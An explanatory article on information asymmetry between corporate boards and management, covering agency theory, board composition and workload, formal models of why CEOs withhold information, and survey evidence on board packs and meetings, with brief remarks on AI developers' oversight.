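# Information Asymmetry Between Corporate Boards and Management, and What It Implies for Oversight of AI Risk

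## What boards do and why directors know less than executives

A company's board of directors has legal authority over its executives, but directors learn most of what they know about the company from them. Economists call the gap between what management knows and what the board knows *information asymmetry*. It matters most when a board must judge a danger that staff see first, such as a fault in an aircraft or a risk found in a model evaluation (a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do). Researchers have studied boards for more than fifty years, but mostly those of ordinary listed companies and banks, so applying their findings to AI developers requires inference.

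### Who sits on a board

Shareholders own a large company, but management, made up of the CEO and the other full-time executives, runs it. The board stands between the two. Steven Boivie, a management scholar at Texas A&M University, calls it "the highest legal authority of the firm" in Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016). He lists its duties as hiring and firing the CEO, setting the CEO's pay, approving or rejecting major strategic decisions, and counseling the top managers.

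Most directors of large American companies are independent, meaning they are not employees and have no material tie to the company (older papers call them "outside directors"). Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm that tracks the boards of the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies, counts 86% of their directors as independent, up from 78% a generation ago. Inside directors are executives of the company, and often the CEO is the only one. The CEO also chairs the board at 39% of these companies, down from 73% in 2004.

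Boards have about eleven members, and much of their work happens in committees, small groups of directors who prepare a subject for the full board. Listed American companies must have an audit committee, which oversees financial reporting, internal controls and the outside auditors; a compensation committee, which handles executive pay; and a governance committee, which handles board membership and succession. Other committees are optional, and most companies have none. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026), a law article, reports that 14.9% of S&P 500 companies had a technology committee and 2.4% had a cybersecurity committee, based on their 2024 shareholder filings. At other companies, technical risks go to the full board or to a committee whose main job is something else.

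These are one-tier boards, the usual form in the United States and the United Kingdom, where executives and independent directors sit on a single body. British practice more strongly favours separating the roles of chair and CEO. German public companies have two boards, and nobody may sit on both. The management board, or *Vorstand*, runs the business. The supervisory board, or *Aufsichtsrat*, appoints the members of the management board, oversees them and can remove them for good cause. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, employee representatives hold half the supervisory seats. The split makes it clear who oversees whom, but supervisory directors also work part-time and rely heavily on the management board's reports. Employee members may know things about the shop floor that the others do not, which is perhaps the only way the German design directly affects what the board knows.

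### The agency problem

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means observed that shareholders in America's largest companies had become so numerous and scattered that control had passed to managers who owned little of what they ran. Economists now treat this as a case of the agency problem, which arises when people act on behalf of others who have different aims and cannot fully observe them.

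Michael Jensen and William Meckling developed a theory of this conflict between owners and managers in 1976. If a manager owns the whole company, every dollar it spends on a grander office makes her a dollar poorer. If she sells 90% of the shares, the same dollar costs her only ten cents, but she still enjoys the entire office. Buyers foresee this and pay less for the shares, so the manager has a reason to accept supervision. Jensen and Meckling called the loss agency costs and divided it into three parts: what the owners spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on guaranteeing good conduct, and the waste that remains after both. Stulz (2025), in *The lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency "the cornerstone of modern corporate finance".

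Ten cents in the dollar is also a generous assumption. *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (Jensen, 1993) reported that the median CEO among the 1,000 largest American firms held 0.2% of the firm's shares in 1991, so a wasted dollar cost that CEO a fifth of a cent.

A company's owners cannot see everything its executives do, so someone has to watch on their behalf. In 1983, Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen explained how companies divide up that task. They broke a decision into four steps: proposing it, ratifying it, carrying it out, and monitoring the result. Executives handle the proposing and carrying out, which together are called *decision management*. Ratifying and monitoring make up *decision control*, which at the top of the company belongs to the board. For example, when management wants a new factory, it draws up the plan and builds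 the plant, while directors approve the plan beforehand and check the results afterwards.

One weakness of the scheme is that both control steps depend on information from the managers being overseen. Managers write the forecast that directors ratify and the progress report that directors use to judge it. Fama and Jensen knew this, and expected top managers to sit on boards partly because they have specific knowledge that outsiders lack. American boards have since come to include fewer managers.

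### What directors do not know

*How Boards Can Be Better*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article from the time of the subprime mortgage crisis, defines information asymmetry as the difference between the information available to management and what management presents to the board. That is slightly too narrow. If management presents all its information in 400 pages and a director absorbs 40, there is no asymmetry under this definition, even though the director knows much less than management. It seems better to compare what the two groups know.

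Information asymmetry differs from uncertainty that the board and management share. If the CEO of a drug company has read early reports of liver damage in a trial and the directors have not, there is an asymmetry that a better reporting system would fix. But if neither the CEO nor the directors know whether the drug will harm one patient in ten thousand after five years of use, only more research can tell them. Boards that confuse the two will demand franker reports when they need more trials, or accept that nobody could have known about a problem when somebody did. There is also a middle case, in which a laboratory technician knows about a problem but the CEO does not, because the information was not passed all the way up.

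Directors need information both to advise management and to monitor it, which includes overruling or dismissing it if necessary. These roles can conflict, because a CEO who reports a problem early gets better advice but also gives the board a reason for dismissal. Economists have built formal models on this tension to explain why CEOs withhold information.

### Eight weeks a year

The most obvious cause of the gap is time. S&P 500 boards met 7.7 times on average in 2024, slightly less often than twenty years earlier, Shapira and colleagues report. Independent directors now spend more than 300 hours a year on the role, up from less than 250 a decade ago, according to the 2025 director survey in *Surveys & Benchmarking*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* reports 321 hours for directors of public companies, including preparation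 and travel, and 150 for those of private companies. The public-company figure is about eight working weeks. An executive on an ordinary full-time schedule works about six times as many hours, nearly all of them inside the company.

Many directors also have other jobs or sit on several boards. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that 46% of the people who joined S&P 500 boards in 2026 still held a job elsewhere, and 37% were current or former CEOs. *Benchmarking Against the Spencer Stuart S&P 500 Board Practices Report*, by the law firm Davis Polk, reports that 38% of directors serve on one board, 32% on two and 10% on four or more.

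In the remaining weeks, directors learn about the company largely from the board pack, the papers that management usually writes and sends out before a meeting. The MIT Sloan article cites a survey, now old, in which more than two-thirds of directors had no independent source of information. Longer hours would help somewhat, but directors need some distance from the company to be credible judges of the CEO, and NACD notes that a director who spends too much time there starts to raise doubts about independence.

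### What observers of boards have found

Early researchers found that boards advised executives more than they controlled them. After field work among directors, Myles Mace concluded in 1971 that they gave advice, supplied "some sort of discipline" and stepped in during a crisis if the CEO had to be replaced. In *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, a survey of the research, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) explain that the advice mostly meant acting as a sounding board, while the discipline came from executives knowing that they would periodically have to appear before their peers. In 1989, Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver thought boards were so passive that they provided little discipline.

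Directors described a larger role for themselves in a study that Ada Demb and Friedrich Neubauer published in 1992. In one questionnaire, 75% of respondents said that they set strategy, policy or overall direction, while 45% mentioned overseeing top management and 23% mentioned acting as a watchdog for shareholders. The contrast with Mace may partly reflect geography, since only about 4% of Demb and Neubauer's respondents were American, and partly how directors like to see themselves. CEOs have become more likely to lose their jobs since the 1970s, so boards have probably become tougher. Even so, Adams and colleagues find it hard to see how a board could detect wrongdoing by managers directly. They think boards depend on auditors, regulators and sometimes the press.

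Jensen's 1993 article made information central to the criticism of boards. He wrote that the CEO almost always determines both the agenda and the information the board receives, which hampers even very talented directors. Boards also valued politeness over frankness, which made the problem worse. His leading example was General Motors, whose board removed the CEO only in 1992, after a decade of poor investment and losses of $6.5 billion over the previous two years.

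He offered no data for his claim about agendas, and studies using board minutes came later. He did compare the investment of 432 companies over the 1980s with a benchmark that earned 10% a year. On his preferred measure, General Motors fell about $100 billion short, but the average company beat the benchmark by about $1.1 billion. His figures show that some very large failures went uncorrected for years. That is equally consistent with boards that didn't know about the problems and boards that knew but were too timid to act.

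In *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and colleagues (2016) shifted the question from directors' motives to their ability to monitor. After reviewing almost 300 articles, they concluded that in most cases even qualified, willing directors could not monitor a large company continuously. Three of them described ten barriers to oversight in an article for practitioners, FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016). Some barriers affect individual directors, such as the demands of another job. Others come from the board (infrequent meetings, deference, a powerful CEO) or from the company's size and complexity. Their example is General Electric, which in 2015 had revenues of $117 billion, more than 300,000 employees, and part-time directors who attended 13 board meetings. They wrote that some firms may be "too big to monitor", in a passage that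 Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016) reproduces.

They think directors do better as advisers and on short tasks, such as replacing a CEO or weighing an acquisition, and they expect continuous monitoring to fail. The General Electric case illustrates the difficulty of monitoring but doesn't measure it, and a list of barriers doesn't show how much a board would catch if it lowered one of them.

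Boivie and his co-authors propose a different remedy from Jensen's. Jensen wanted the CEO to be the only insider on the board, with other executives attending as guests, because people who report to the CEO cannot criticise the CEO to his or her face. Boivie and his co-authors would bring a few insiders back, because directors with only one insider on the board come to rely on that person for information about the company. Which of them is right depends on whether a subordinate with a board seat would say anything the CEO had not cleared. American boards have mostly followed Jensen on insiders but have been slower to adopt his proposal for an independent chair who helps set the agenda. Independent chairs now lead 42% of S&P 500 boards.

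Shapira and colleagues go further than Boivie, arguing that boards are now limited by their collective attention rather than by the supply of information. For example, Lockheed Martin gave its governance committee oversight of environmental and social matters in 2018, but the committee still met four times a year. They somewhat overstate how fixed this capacity is, since NACD's respondents report more hours and some of Shapira's interviewees describe extra informal meetings. But if they are even half right, sending directors more documents could leave them knowing less about what matters.

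### The selection problem

Such disputes are hard to settle by comparing the performance of companies whose boards differ in size or share of insiders, because companies choose their boards in response to their circumstances. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with two firms, shown here with invented numbers. Let *n* be the number of directors. Company A runs a simple business, and its performance is 100 − (*n* − 8)². Company B runs a sprawling business that needs more kinds of expertise, and its performance is 70 − (*n* − 14)². Each picks the board size that suits it best, so A has eight directors and scores 100, and B has fourteen and scores 70.

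A researcher who sees only those two results will draw a line through them and conclude that each extra director lowers the score by five points. If B believes this and cuts its board to eight, it will expect to score 100 but will score 34.

Any comparison of independent and insider boards has the same problem. A company that outsiders find hard to understand has good reason to keep more insiders on its board, and may earn more or less than others for reasons unrelated to its board. Causation can also run backwards, as when a company in trouble appoints independent directors to reassure investors. Adams and colleagues add that a board that looks badly designed may be the best available solution to a hard problem, though it may also be a mistake. To measure a board's effect on a company, researchers therefore look for changes that the company did not choose, such as a new law that forces it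 to appoint independent directors, or the sudden death of an independent director.

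## Why a CEO may withhold information from the board

Because data on boards are hard to interpret, economists also model what a CEO and a board each want and work out what a self-interested CEO would tell the directors. The best-known of these models, in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007), builds on the conflict between the board's advising and monitoring roles. An independent board is more likely to overrule a CEO who shares what she knows, so she may tell it less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a board that is friendly to management.

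A weak board could use this conclusion as an excuse, so the assumptions behind it matter. The equations below follow the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005).

### What the CEO and the board want

Suppose a drug company has to decide how much more testing a new medicine needs before launch. (The drug is an illustration; Adams and Ferreira write about "projects" in general.) Let ε be the amount of testing that is best for shareholders. Beforehand, it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If the company chooses an amount *y*, shareholders lose (*y* − ε)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

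The CEO prefers slightly less testing than shareholders do, ε − *g*. She also gains a private benefit *b* from making the decision herself, by which Adams and Ferreira mean the pleasure of being in charge, the respect of subordinates, and her reputation with other employers.

Nobody knows ε at the start, but the CEO learns where to look for it, for example that the problem is in the liver and not the heart. Directors have time to investigate only one subject. If they know which one matters, they investigate it and learn ε. Otherwise they have to guess from an endless list and learn nothing. The directors therefore need the CEO to tell them where to look, and she needs their expertise to judge what is there.

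Events then run in this order:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is, on a scale *I* from 0 to 1.
2. The CEO learns which subject matters. With probability 1 − *c* the board learns it too, without her help. With probability *c* only she knows, and she decides whether to tell the board.
3. Directors investigate and choose how hard to monitor. Their monitoring intensity, π, is the probability that they take control of the decision.
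4. With probability π the board decides. Otherwise the CEO decides, after hearing the directors' advice.

Monitoring reduces the directors' payoff by π²/(2*I*), which reflects effort and the unpleasantness of opposing the CEO. The reduction is smaller for more independent directors. Independence in this model therefore means willingness to overrule the CEO, which is not quite the same as having no material tie to the company.

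### Advice as cheap talk

If the CEO keeps control, the directors may know ε, but they can't simply tell her, because she will subtract *g* from whatever number she believes. Directors would therefore be tempted to add *g* to the true figure. She would expect that and subtract more, and soon she could learn nothing about ε from the numbers they gave her.

A CEO's report to the board is what economists call *cheap talk* if the CEO can say anything without direct penalty and the board can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that in cheap talk, a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can credibly say only which range the truth lies in. As their interests move further apart, the ranges become fewer and wider.

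In Adams and Ferreira's model, the number of ranges, *N*, is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*g*), rounded up. If *g* is 0.05, the formula gives 2.70, so *N* is 3. The directors can say "low" (below 0.13), "middle" (0.13 to 0.47) or "high" (above 0.47). The CEO takes the midpoint of the range and subtracts 0.05, so she chooses 0.02, 0.25 or 0.68. If a director finds that ε is exactly 0.13, the first boundary, the CEO's responses to "low" and "middle" would both miss ε by about 0.12, so the director gains nothing by misreporting. With more than three ranges, there would always be some value of ε at which a director would gain by misreporting.

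The advice is coarse but still useful. Without it, the variance of ε is 1/12, or 0.0833, which Adams and Ferreira call σ²M. With it, the remaining variance is

σ²ε = 1/(12*N*²) + *g*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

which is 0.0159 here. Advice removes about four-fifths of the CEO's uncertainty.

In this model, the CEO can stay silent about which subject matters, but she can't lie about it. Only the board's advice is cheap talk, meaning that it is non-binding and can't be verified.

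### When silence pays

The CEO needs to predict how hard the board will monitor her. If directors know ε and take control, they choose exactly the right amount and shareholders lose nothing. If they leave the choice to the CEO, the expected loss is σ²ε + *g*², because their advice is imprecise and she is biased. Directors weigh that gain against the cost of monitoring, and choose

π = *I*(σ²ε + *g*²).

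If directors don't know ε, their best choice is ½, which gives an expected loss of σ²M. Leaving the choice to an equally ignorant CEO gives σ²M + *g*². Taking control only removes her bias, so they take control with a probability of only π = *Ig*². The CEO therefore raises her chance of losing control by *I*σ²ε if she tells the board what she knows.

Now take her side. If she speaks and keeps control, she loses σ²ε to imprecise advice and enjoys *b*. If she speaks and the board takes over, it chooses ε, which is *g* away from what she wanted, so she loses *g*². If she stays silent, she loses σ²M when she keeps control and σ²M + *g*² when she doesn't. Her net gain from speaking works out as

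(σ²M − σ²ε) + *I*σ²ε × σ²ε − *I*σ²ε × *b*.

The opening term is the value of better advice. The middle term is small and reflects the fact that if directors are going to overrule her, she would rather they knew what they were doing. The last term is the extra risk of losing control multiplied by what control is worth to her. Speaking pays as long as the board's independence is no higher than

*I*′ = (σ²M − σ²ε) / [σ²ε(*b* − σ²ε)].

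Above this threshold she reveals nothing. If *b* is smaller than σ²ε, she always speaks.

When *g* is 0.05, the CEO withholds information from boards whose independence exceeds about 4.23/(*b* − 0.016), where *b* is the value she places on control. At *b* = 4 the threshold is 1.06. Independence can't exceed 1, so she tells every board what she knows. At *b* = 8 the threshold is 0.53, so she tells a board with independence of 0.5 everything she knows and a board with independence of 0.6 nothing.

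Her bias matters too. If *g* doubles to 0.1, directors can describe only two ranges, their advice is worth less to her, and an informed board has more reason to take over. At *b* = 4 the threshold then falls from above 1 to 0.43. Once *g* reaches 0.25 there is only one range, so the advice is worthless and the CEO has no reason to tell a monitoring board anything. (A footnote in the working paper puts this limit at 1/12, but the formula for *N* gives 1/4.)

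These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because monitoring in the model is extremely weak. Even a fully independent and fully informed board takes control less than 2% of the time, so the CEO hides information only if she cares enormously about control, and *b* = 8 is almost a hundred times the expected loss from choosing with no information at all. This result comes from the size of the monitoring cost and is not evidence about real CEOs. If that cost were one-fiftieth as large, a fully independent, informed board would take control 92% of the time, and the CEO would start to hide information from it once *b* passed about 0.10.

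### Why shareholders might choose a friendly board

Shareholders choose the board knowing how the CEO will respond. If the threshold is 1 or more, they choose a fully independent board, and the CEO tells it everything. If the threshold is below 1, they can either reduce the board's independence to *I*′ so that the CEO shares her information, or keep the board fully independent and accept that she will withhold it.

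Whether a friendly or a fully independent board is better for shareholders depends mostly on *c*, the probability that only the CEO has the information. In the version of the model with easier monitoring, setting *b* at 0.2 puts the threshold at 0.46. A friendly board at that threshold learns everything the CEO knows and takes control 42% of the time, and shareholders' expected loss is 0.011. With a fully independent board, the loss is 0.001 when directors find the information themselves and 0.086 when they don't. The friendly board is therefore better if *c* is above roughly 11%.

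Adams and Ferreira prove more generally that there is always some level of *c* above which shareholders prefer a board that the CEO will talk to. A tougher board isn't necessarily better when managers can hide more, because a tough board can do little without another source of information. The result also supports giving boards other sources, since an independent board does better as *c* falls.

The effect of *b*, the value the CEO places on control, is less regular. As *b* rises, the best board at first becomes friendlier. Eventually the CEO demands so much leniency in return for sharing information that shareholders appoint a fully independent board and expect her to tell it nothing. Two companies could therefore have equally independent boards, one because its CEO tells the directors everything and the other because its CEO would tell them nothing anyway. Adams and Ferreira say it would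 be difficult to test how much managers share, although researchers have tested how independence relates to company results.

A two-tier board can avoid the trade-off by having one body advise and another monitor, so that the CEO can consult the advisers without helping the monitors. Adams and Ferreira find that making directors more independent can hurt shareholders under a one-tier board but not under a two-tier one. However, because one-tier boards reach the ideal outcome more often, Adams and Ferreira would let shareholders choose between the two structures. They also suggest that the audit committee of a one-tier board already does part of a supervisory board's job.

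Separating a board's advisers from its monitors seems to help advice more than oversight. The CEO speaks freely to the advisers because the monitors won't hear what she says, so the monitors, who have the power to stop her, still lack the facts. German supervisory boards are exposed to the same problem.

### Could the board make silence costly?

The CEO in this model faces no penalty for keeping quiet. Economists have two standard reasons to doubt that she could withhold information without consequence.

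A CEO's silence can be revealing. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how this works when the listener can check what the speaker discloses. Suppose directors know that the CEO has a test score between 0 and 100. If the score is 100, she will show it. Silence therefore means 99 or less, so a CEO with 99 will show hers too, and so on down the scale until only the worst score stays hidden. A sceptical board that reasons this way would learn the score without asking.

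Directors can take a CEO's silence about a test score as a sign that the score is bad, which gives her a reason to disclose it. This argument doesn't work for the CEO in Adams and Ferreira's model, who knows which subject the directors should look into. From her silence, they can infer that there is something to find, but not where. Even with scores, the argument weakens if directors aren't sure that a test took place, because a CEO with bad news can then pass for one with no news, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985.

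A CEO might also share information because the board can punish silence, for example by writing a duty to report into the CEO's contract. Adams and Ferreira set this possibility aside because directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what to ask for, and if the CEO often has nothing to report, the board will end up punishing a CEO who has withheld nothing.

The theory of friendly boards is convincing when directors couldn't have known what kind of information to demand, but much less so for problems of a foreseeable type. A drug company's directors can't know which side effect will appear, but they can require a report of every serious one, just as an AI developer's directors could require the result of every model evaluation.

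The model is also limited because its CEO fears losing control of one decision, not losing her job. The difference may be small in practice. Adams and Ferreira cite Joseph Bower, who wrote in 2002 that formally overruling a CEO by a vote is "tantamount to firing the CEO". But a CEO who has hidden something may also fear being fired or sued if the board finds out later. Adding that fear to the model would give her a reason to disclose.

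### Promises and hostile boards

A CEO might also share information if directors could promise in advance how they would react. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016) study this in *Biased Boards*, using a model where the CEO can lie. The board must decide how much the company invests, and the right amount is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The CEO has a private signal about which it is, and wants to invest more than shareholders do.

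Suppose a CEO's signal is right 90% of the time and she wants to invest 0.5 more than the directors do. If the directors believed her, they would invest 0.1 if she reported bad news and 0.9 if she reported good news. When her news is bad, she wants to invest 0.6, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, so she would report good news. The directors foresee this and invest 0.5 whatever she says.

Friendlier directors, who themselves prefer to invest 0.1 too much, would invest 0.2 after bad news and 1.0 after good news. Both amounts are 0.4 away from the 0.6 the CEO wants, so she no longer gains by lying. With these directors, the company slightly overinvests every time, but the board has good information, and shareholders' expected loss falls from 0.125 to 0.05.

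Unbiased directors can achieve exactly the same result if they commit beforehand to investing 0.2 after bad news and 1.0 after good news, which means responding to bad news more gently than they will want to once they hear it. A friendly board can substitute for this commitment when nobody would believe it. This suggests that a board that can credibly promise not to punish early disclosure may not need to appoint friendly directors or be lenient about anything else.

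Friendliness also stops helping the board when the CEO knows little. If her signal were right only 60% of the time, directors would need a bias of 0.4 to get her to tell the truth, and the loss would rise to 0.2, more than they would lose by ignoring her.

Baldenius and colleagues then let the directors investigate for themselves, which takes effort. A friendly board investigates little. The directors who investigate most are those who want to invest less than shareholders do, such as accountants worried about their reputations or representatives of lenders, because they disagree with the CEO and so have the most to gain from finding out the truth. The best board therefore leans against the CEO if it can make credible promises or if she doesn't know much. It leans towards her only if she knows a lot and the board can't commit to anything. This doesn't matter when the CEO's bias is slight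 or very strong, because a slightly biased CEO will tell the truth to an unbiased board, and a very biased one will lie to any board that shareholders would want.

The paper also finds a drawback to credible promises by the board. Directors who expect the CEO to share information investigate less. When she has little to tell them, shareholders can be better off with a board that can't make such promises and knows it has to find things out for itself.

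### Directors who find out for themselves

In Adams and Ferreira's model, nothing the directors do changes their chance of learning what the CEO knows. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) drops that assumption. It divides directors into monitors, who try to uncover the CEO's information, and advisers, who look for facts she doesn't have. The board's size is fixed, so adding monitors leaves fewer advisers. If the monitors succeed, the CEO can't bias the decision even when she has formal authority to make it, because the board would veto a biased choice.

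They find that a strongly biased CEO may want more monitors on the board than shareholders do. A board full of advisers expects to find valuable information, so it prefers to make decisions itself. A board full of monitors has less to contribute and is more willing to leave decisions with the CEO, so she accepts more scrutiny to stay in charge. A CEO's enthusiasm for strict monitoring is therefore not good evidence that she has little to hide.

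In Baldenius and colleagues' model, the CEO also chooses how complex the company's projects are. Complex projects give her a larger information advantage, so the board loses more by taking decisions away from her. Shareholders can respond by filling the board with advisers before she chooses, which commits the board to making the decision itself. The CEO creates part of the information asymmetry here. If the same is true of real companies, some of the complexity that boards accept as a fact of the business is management's choice.

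### Other executives as informants

These models all have one insider, the CEO. *Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (Raheja, 2005) adds the CEO's subordinates. In its model, the CEO proposes a project, and a board of executives and independent directors votes on it. The executives know whether the project is good. The independent directors don't, and finding out isn't worth the effort unless an insider helps them.

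Executives have a reason to support a bad project because they share in its private benefits. But independent directors choose the next CEO, and they can favour executives who told them the truth. When several executives sit on the board, competition for the top job makes each of them more willing to share what they know. However, executives also vote, and too many of them can push a bad project through. Adding independent directors offsets that, but larger groups find it harder to coordinate.

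Jensen and Boivie's group disagree about how many insiders a board should have. Raheja's answer to Jensen is that subordinates might criticise the CEO if they want the CEO's job and the independent directors decide who gets it. In Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005), she argued that it is a mistake for the CEO to be the only executive on a board, and that "it's better if other managers are there to check each other". She thought that fast-moving, high-tech companies with a lot of proprietary information should have more executives on their boards, and that companies in mature industries could rely more on outsiders.

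An executive who hopes to become CEO gains nothing by speaking up to the board if the CEO effectively picks her own successor or if directors usually hire from outside. Even when speaking up could help him win the job, he has more reason to report the CEO's bad project than a problem in his own department.

### Who decides if nobody speaks

Harris and Raviv (2008), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, ask whether insiders or outsiders should control the board's decisions. In their 2005 draft, the right size for a company depends on one fact that insiders know from their daily work and another that outside directors can learn only with effort. Insiders want the company to be bigger than shareholders would like, so when outsiders decide, insiders report their fact only as a rough range. This is cheap talk again, this time with management as the speaker and the board as the listener.

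Outside directors who have learned nothing should hand the decision back to insiders, unless the insiders' bias would do more harm than their information does good. Shareholders can even be better off with insiders in control, partly because outsiders in control can make decisions without studying the issue. Insiders in control won't hand a decision to outsiders who know nothing, so outside directors who want any influence have to study. But shareholders are certain to be better off with insiders in control only if the insiders' information is "critical", which requires it to be more than six times as important as what outsiders could learn. In most other cases where the theory gives a clear answer, including when both sides' information matters about equally, shareholders prefer outsiders in control. The theory therefore supports insider control only at companies that are exceptionally hard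 to understand.

Harris and Raviv also describe an experiment that suggests the friendly-board theory is incomplete. Ann Gillette and colleagues (2003) studied boards on which insiders knew the quality of each project and wanted to accept all of them. Outsiders did not know the quality but could veto projects. The average project lost money, so outsiders had good reason to reject everything unless they heard something useful. In theory, either outsiders would veto every project or the board would accept only the good ones. In the experiment, boards accepted only the good ones in the vast majority of cases.

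In Adams and Ferreira's model, a CEO who says nothing usually gets her way, so silence is attractive. In the experiment, by contrast, insiders who gave the outsiders no reason to approve a project could expect a veto. Uninformed directors can therefore have a lot of power over decisions that need their approval, provided they are willing to refuse when in doubt, but very little over decisions that go ahead unless they object. Harris and Raviv suspect that the result would disappear if the average project were profitable, because outsiders would then approve everything by default.

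### Choosing what evidence to produce

A CEO who needs the board's approval can also influence the decision by choosing which test to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the standard theory of this, called *Bayesian persuasion*, in 2011. In their model, the persuader decides what to measure, and nobody lies or hides a result.

Suppose directors think there is a 30% chance that a new design is safe, and will approve it if they become at least 50% sure. The CEO wants approval whether or not the design is safe. If she commissioned a perfect test, the board would approve 30% of the time. Instead she picks a test that every safe design passes and that three in seven unsafe designs also pass. Now 60% of designs pass, and half of those are unsafe. The directors understand the test, but they approve every design that passes because it has a 50% chance of being safe. The CEO gets approval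 twice as often as she would with a perfect test.

If the directors insisted on being 90% sure that a design was safe, the same test would no longer persuade them. The CEO would do best to choose a test that only about 5% of unsafe designs pass. The board would then approve a third of all designs, and one in ten of those would be unsafe. Here a board that is harder to convince gets better information, whereas a tough board in Adams and Ferreira's model gets none. As in the experiment, the CEO can't go ahead without the board's approval.

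The theory assumes that the CEO shows the directors whatever result she gets. If she can run five tests and show them only the one that came out well, a pass means much less, and making the test harder to pass won't fix that. Directors would need to choose the test themselves or see a list of every test the company ran.

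## Who sets the agenda and what directors see

A CEO can steer a board without hiding anything from it by deciding which matters come before the directors, when, and with which options. Researchers call this power *agenda control*. Jensen claimed that the CEO almost always has it. Some evidence on this claim now comes from surveys of the people who organise board meetings and from a study of what directors said and how they voted.

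### From proposal to board pack

The head of a chemicals division who wants the board to approve a new plant must first get her request onto the agenda. The corporate secretary, the employee who organises the board's meetings, prepares the agenda at 59% of organisations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026). The figure comes from a report by the Society for Corporate Governance, an American association for corporate secretaries, and Board Intelligence, a British firm that sells board-reporting software. Morrison's *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (2026) quotes one secretary who told the researchers, "Nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there."

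Much of the agenda takes shape months before the meeting. Morrison reports that 89% of the organisations draw up an annual board calendar. One secretary described gathering input from managers and then asking the board to approve a two-year calendar. Directors can amend the calendar and the chair can ask for an extra item, but they can't request a subject they haven't heard of.

These figures only partly support Jensen. The secretary works for the company but often answers to the chair as well as the CEO, and the survey doesn't show who prevails when the two disagree.

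Someone in the chemicals division then writes the paper, with a senior executive as its sponsor. Company secretaries differ in how they handle these papers, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), guidance from Board Intelligence and the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body for secretaries. Some send weak papers back. Others only collect them and rely on the sponsor to check the content, though one admitted that sponsors generally don't have time. Some coach writers on the questions that independent directors will ask, which gives directors clearer answers but also helps management prepare its defence. Only 56% of organisations give writers a clear, detailed brief on what the board wants to know.

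### Four hours for 220 pages

The Institute and Board Intelligence have surveyed 1,857 people at 1,676 organisations since 2018. The average board pack had 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019. Pantelides estimates that reading one would take between seven and 20 hours. According to anecdotal reports, directors spend about four hours, or 65 seconds a page. Van Gaver's *In the boardroom, size matters*, based on work with Cambridge Judge Business School, reports that over half of the boards in a British survey had packs of 200 pages or more, and a few had packs approaching 1,000.

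Papers also arrive late. Directors always receive them five working days ahead at only 48% of organisations, and rarely or never do at 17%.

The people who prepare the packs rated more of them poor or weak than good in the Institute's research, according to Gearing-Bell's *Board reporting*, an account of a conference session on the findings. In the same research, 63% of respondents weren't confident that directors had fully read the pack, and 54% thought its key messages were hard to find. In the American report, half of organisations had heard from directors that papers were too long. An earlier survey by the Institute and Board Intelligence, covered by the governance magazine Board Agenda (2017), found that 74% thought their packs were bigger than necessary.

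The page counts in these surveys are more reliable than the opinions. Board Intelligence was involved in all the surveys, and it earns money from companies that want better board papers. Many respondents also answered through its self-assessment tool, which probably attracted people who already had a problem with their papers.

Managers seem to write long board packs mostly out of caution. One chief financial officer described "saturation bombing", in which managers write down everything they know about a subject and hope that some of it is relevant. The result can still resemble concealment, because management can later point to a warning on page 180 that a director with four hours to read may never have reached.

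Directors can now ask an AI system to summarise a board pack or suggest questions, and one participant in the Institute's discussions thought AI was good at spotting what a paper lacked. It should be able to spot gaps in an argument, such as a plant proposal with no cost estimate, but it won't reveal an accident that nobody wrote down.

### Inside eleven boardrooms

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examines what happens in meetings after directors receive the board papers. It uses minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, with each company supplying one year of minutes from between 2007 and 2009. The minutes are uncensored and cover what each person said. An earlier working paper, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), sets out the coding rules and the detailed results.

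Schwartz-Ziv hand-coded the 4,758 pages of minutes. She divided them into 2,459 issues, each a decision or an update that needed no decision, and sorted the issues into 23 topics. She classed a topic as supervisory if the board's job was mainly to check others' work, as with audits, financial reports, contracts and employee benefits. Managerial topics included strategy, the budget, business projects, and hiring or firing executives.

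For each issue, she noted whether the board asked for more information and whether it took an initiative. A minor initiative was a small change to management's proposal, such as revising the details of a lease. In a major one, the board helped shape the policy, as when one board spent two meetings rewriting the rules on company cars. For decisions, she also noted whether directors had more than one option and whether they voted as the CEO wanted.

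| Measure | Average of the eleven companies | All issues pooled | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue was supervisory | 67% | 69% | 2,459 issues |
| Board had more than one option | 1% | not reported | 1,422 decisions |
| Vote departed from the CEO's proposal, fully or partly | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1,422 decisions |
| Vote was not unanimous | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1,422 decisions |
| Board asked for more information | 8% | 11% | 2,459 issues |
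| Board took an initiative | 8.1% | 9.3% | 2,459 issues |

Boards took at least one active step in 252 of 402 meetings (63%). An active step was an initiative, a request for information or a vote that departed from the CEO's proposal.

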